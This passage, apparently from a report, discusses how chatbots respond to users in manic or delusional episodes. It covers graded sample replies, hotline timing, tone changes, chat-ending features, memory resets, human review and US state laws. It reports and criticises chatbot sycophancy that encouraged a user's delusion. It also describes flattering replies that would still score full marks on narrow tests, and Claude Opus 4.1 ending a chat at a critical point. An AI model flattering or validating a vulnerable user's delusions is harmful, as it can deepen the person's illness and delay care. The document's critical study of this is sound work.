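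The chatbot might contradict him flatly by saying, "Nobody has chosen you. This is a grandiose delusion and you are probably manic. I can't discuss it any further. Please contact a crisis line." This reply may well be accurate, and it points him towards help. But the chatbot can't diagnose mania from a few messages, and a man who feels wonderful has no obvious reason to call a crisis line. He may conclude that someone has interfered with the chatbot, or take the idea to another chatbot that will agree with him.

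A graded reply might be: "I can see how much this matters to you. But I don't see any evidence that someone left those numbers for you, and I was wrong to encourage the idea. I'm more concerned that you've slept three hours a night for four nights. Feeling wonderful on so little sleep can be a sign that you need medical help, so I'd like you to speak to a doctor today. Are you planning to travel or spend money because of this? Let's leave the device until you've slept. Your brother should know how little you're sleeping, and I can help you write to him."

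In this reply, the chatbot disagrees with him about the evidence without diagnosing him. It also gives him a reason to see a doctor that he can accept while still believing in the device. The reply is rather long for someone whose thoughts may be racing, and he could easily ignore most of it. If he goes straight back to the meters, the chatbot should repeat only the advice about sleep and the doctor. If he says he is about to drive through the night, it should drop everything else and ask him not to drive.

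### How a careful reply can go wrong

A chatbot can redirect a user and flatter him in the same sentence. "You're seeing something most people can't, so be sure to rest before you share it" gives good advice about rest, but presents it as preparation for a mission. This reply would get full marks on a test that checks only whether the chatbot recommended rest, so graders need to score flattery separately, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

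Repeating a hotline number is another poor substitute for a response. In the app, GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around its fourth reply and less often later, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's timing is better because the danger usually becomes clearer later. But users can easily ignore a number that appears under every message, and a suicide line may seem irrelevant to someone who is elated. The chatbot should explain why it is suggesting a particular kind of help and ask whether the user has contacted anyone. If the danger is immediate, it should repeat the number anyway.

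A chatbot that suddenly turns cold after weeks of warmth can also do harm. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. Someone who thinks the company is holding a conscious being captive could easily take a new, formal tone as proof that the being has been silenced. The chatbot can stay friendly while it stops agreeing, and can tell the user that it will answer differently and why.

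The most abrupt change a chatbot can make is to end the conversation, as Claude Opus 4.1 did on day 30 of the script instead of answering. Sterna and colleagues note that Anthropic added this ability to protect the model's welfare, not the user's. If the user had been a real person, closing the chat would have cut off contact at the worst point of the illness. A service that closes such a chat should at least leave details of local crisis help on the screen.

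Finally, a chatbot can mistake sincere religion for illness. A woman who writes that God is calling her to become a nun, and who is sleeping well and has talked it over with her priest, needs an ordinary conversation about a big decision. Replying with a helpline would insult her and give her a reason to keep quiet if she later has real trouble. Religious language shouldn't stop the chatbot from asking about sleep, though. A believer may accept a warning from their own tradition more readily than one from psychiatry. For a Buddhist, this could be the sutra's advice not to consider oneself a sage. But a long discussion of scripture might give the user more material to build the belief on.

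### What the service can do

Some users will keep chatting all night however good the replies are. OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use, but users can easily dismiss the suggestion. A firmer option is a night-time cut-off that users set for themselves while they are well. Because most flags are wrong, a company shouldn't impose a cut-off based on a flag alone. Crisis information should remain available after the cut-off. A cut-off also won't stop a determined user from opening another company's chatbot.

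Resetting the chatbot's memory could help too. The company could delete a saved note such as "Colin has discovered a new energy source", and any invented character that goes with it, but keep the warning about his sleep. *DelusionEval*'s finding on long conversations gives some reason to expect better replies after a reset, though nobody has tested this with real users. The company should tell the user beforehand and let him keep a copy of the chats. This may calm any fear that the company is destroying evidence or killing a companion, and a doctor may later need the record.

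Human review is useful only if the reviewer can recognise danger in someone who sounds happy, and can act on it. Someone who read Colin's chats on day 17 could write to him under their own name and ask permission to contact his brother. On day 21 they might need to alert the emergency services, which requires knowing his location and having rules for when to share it.

### Legal duties

American officials have put pressure on AI companies, but the companies' specific legal duties mostly concern suicide. Au Yeung and colleagues report that in December 2025, attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional GenAI presents a danger to the public". *DelusionEval* reports that 42 states backed the demand for safeguards. The letter creates no new legal duty, but attorneys general can sue under existing consumer law.

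Two states have passed laws on companion chatbots, meaning those that can sustain something like a personal relationship. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, but neither requires one for delusions or mania. New York also requires chatbots to remind users regularly during long conversations that they aren't talking to a human. California requires these reminders for minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. The reminders would probably do little for a user who believes that an AI has become conscious, because he already knows that it isn't human.

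### Families and life after an episode

Relatives often notice the problem first, so a company should give them a way to report it. Staff may be barred by privacy rules from telling a wife what her husband has written, but they can listen to her and have a trained person look at the account. The company could also publish advice for families, suggesting that they ask about sleep before discussing the belief, avoid mocking it, and stay in touch even if the person won't change his mind. This advice is inferred from meditators' accounts of what helped them and has not been tested in families of chatbot users.

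People who recover may still need help because episodes can recur, as Ms. A's did. A returning user could ask the service to keep memory off, refuse to play characters and end chats at 10 p.m. A doctor or relative could help choose these settings, ideally before the user starts chatting again.

The Human Line Project offers support from people who have been through something similar, much as Cheetah House does for meditators. Someone who feels ashamed of having believed a chatbot may find it easier to talk to a person like Allan Brooks than to a doctor. But a support group can't treat mania, and a user who is still certain of his mission has little reason to join one. In his case, the group may help most by advising his family.
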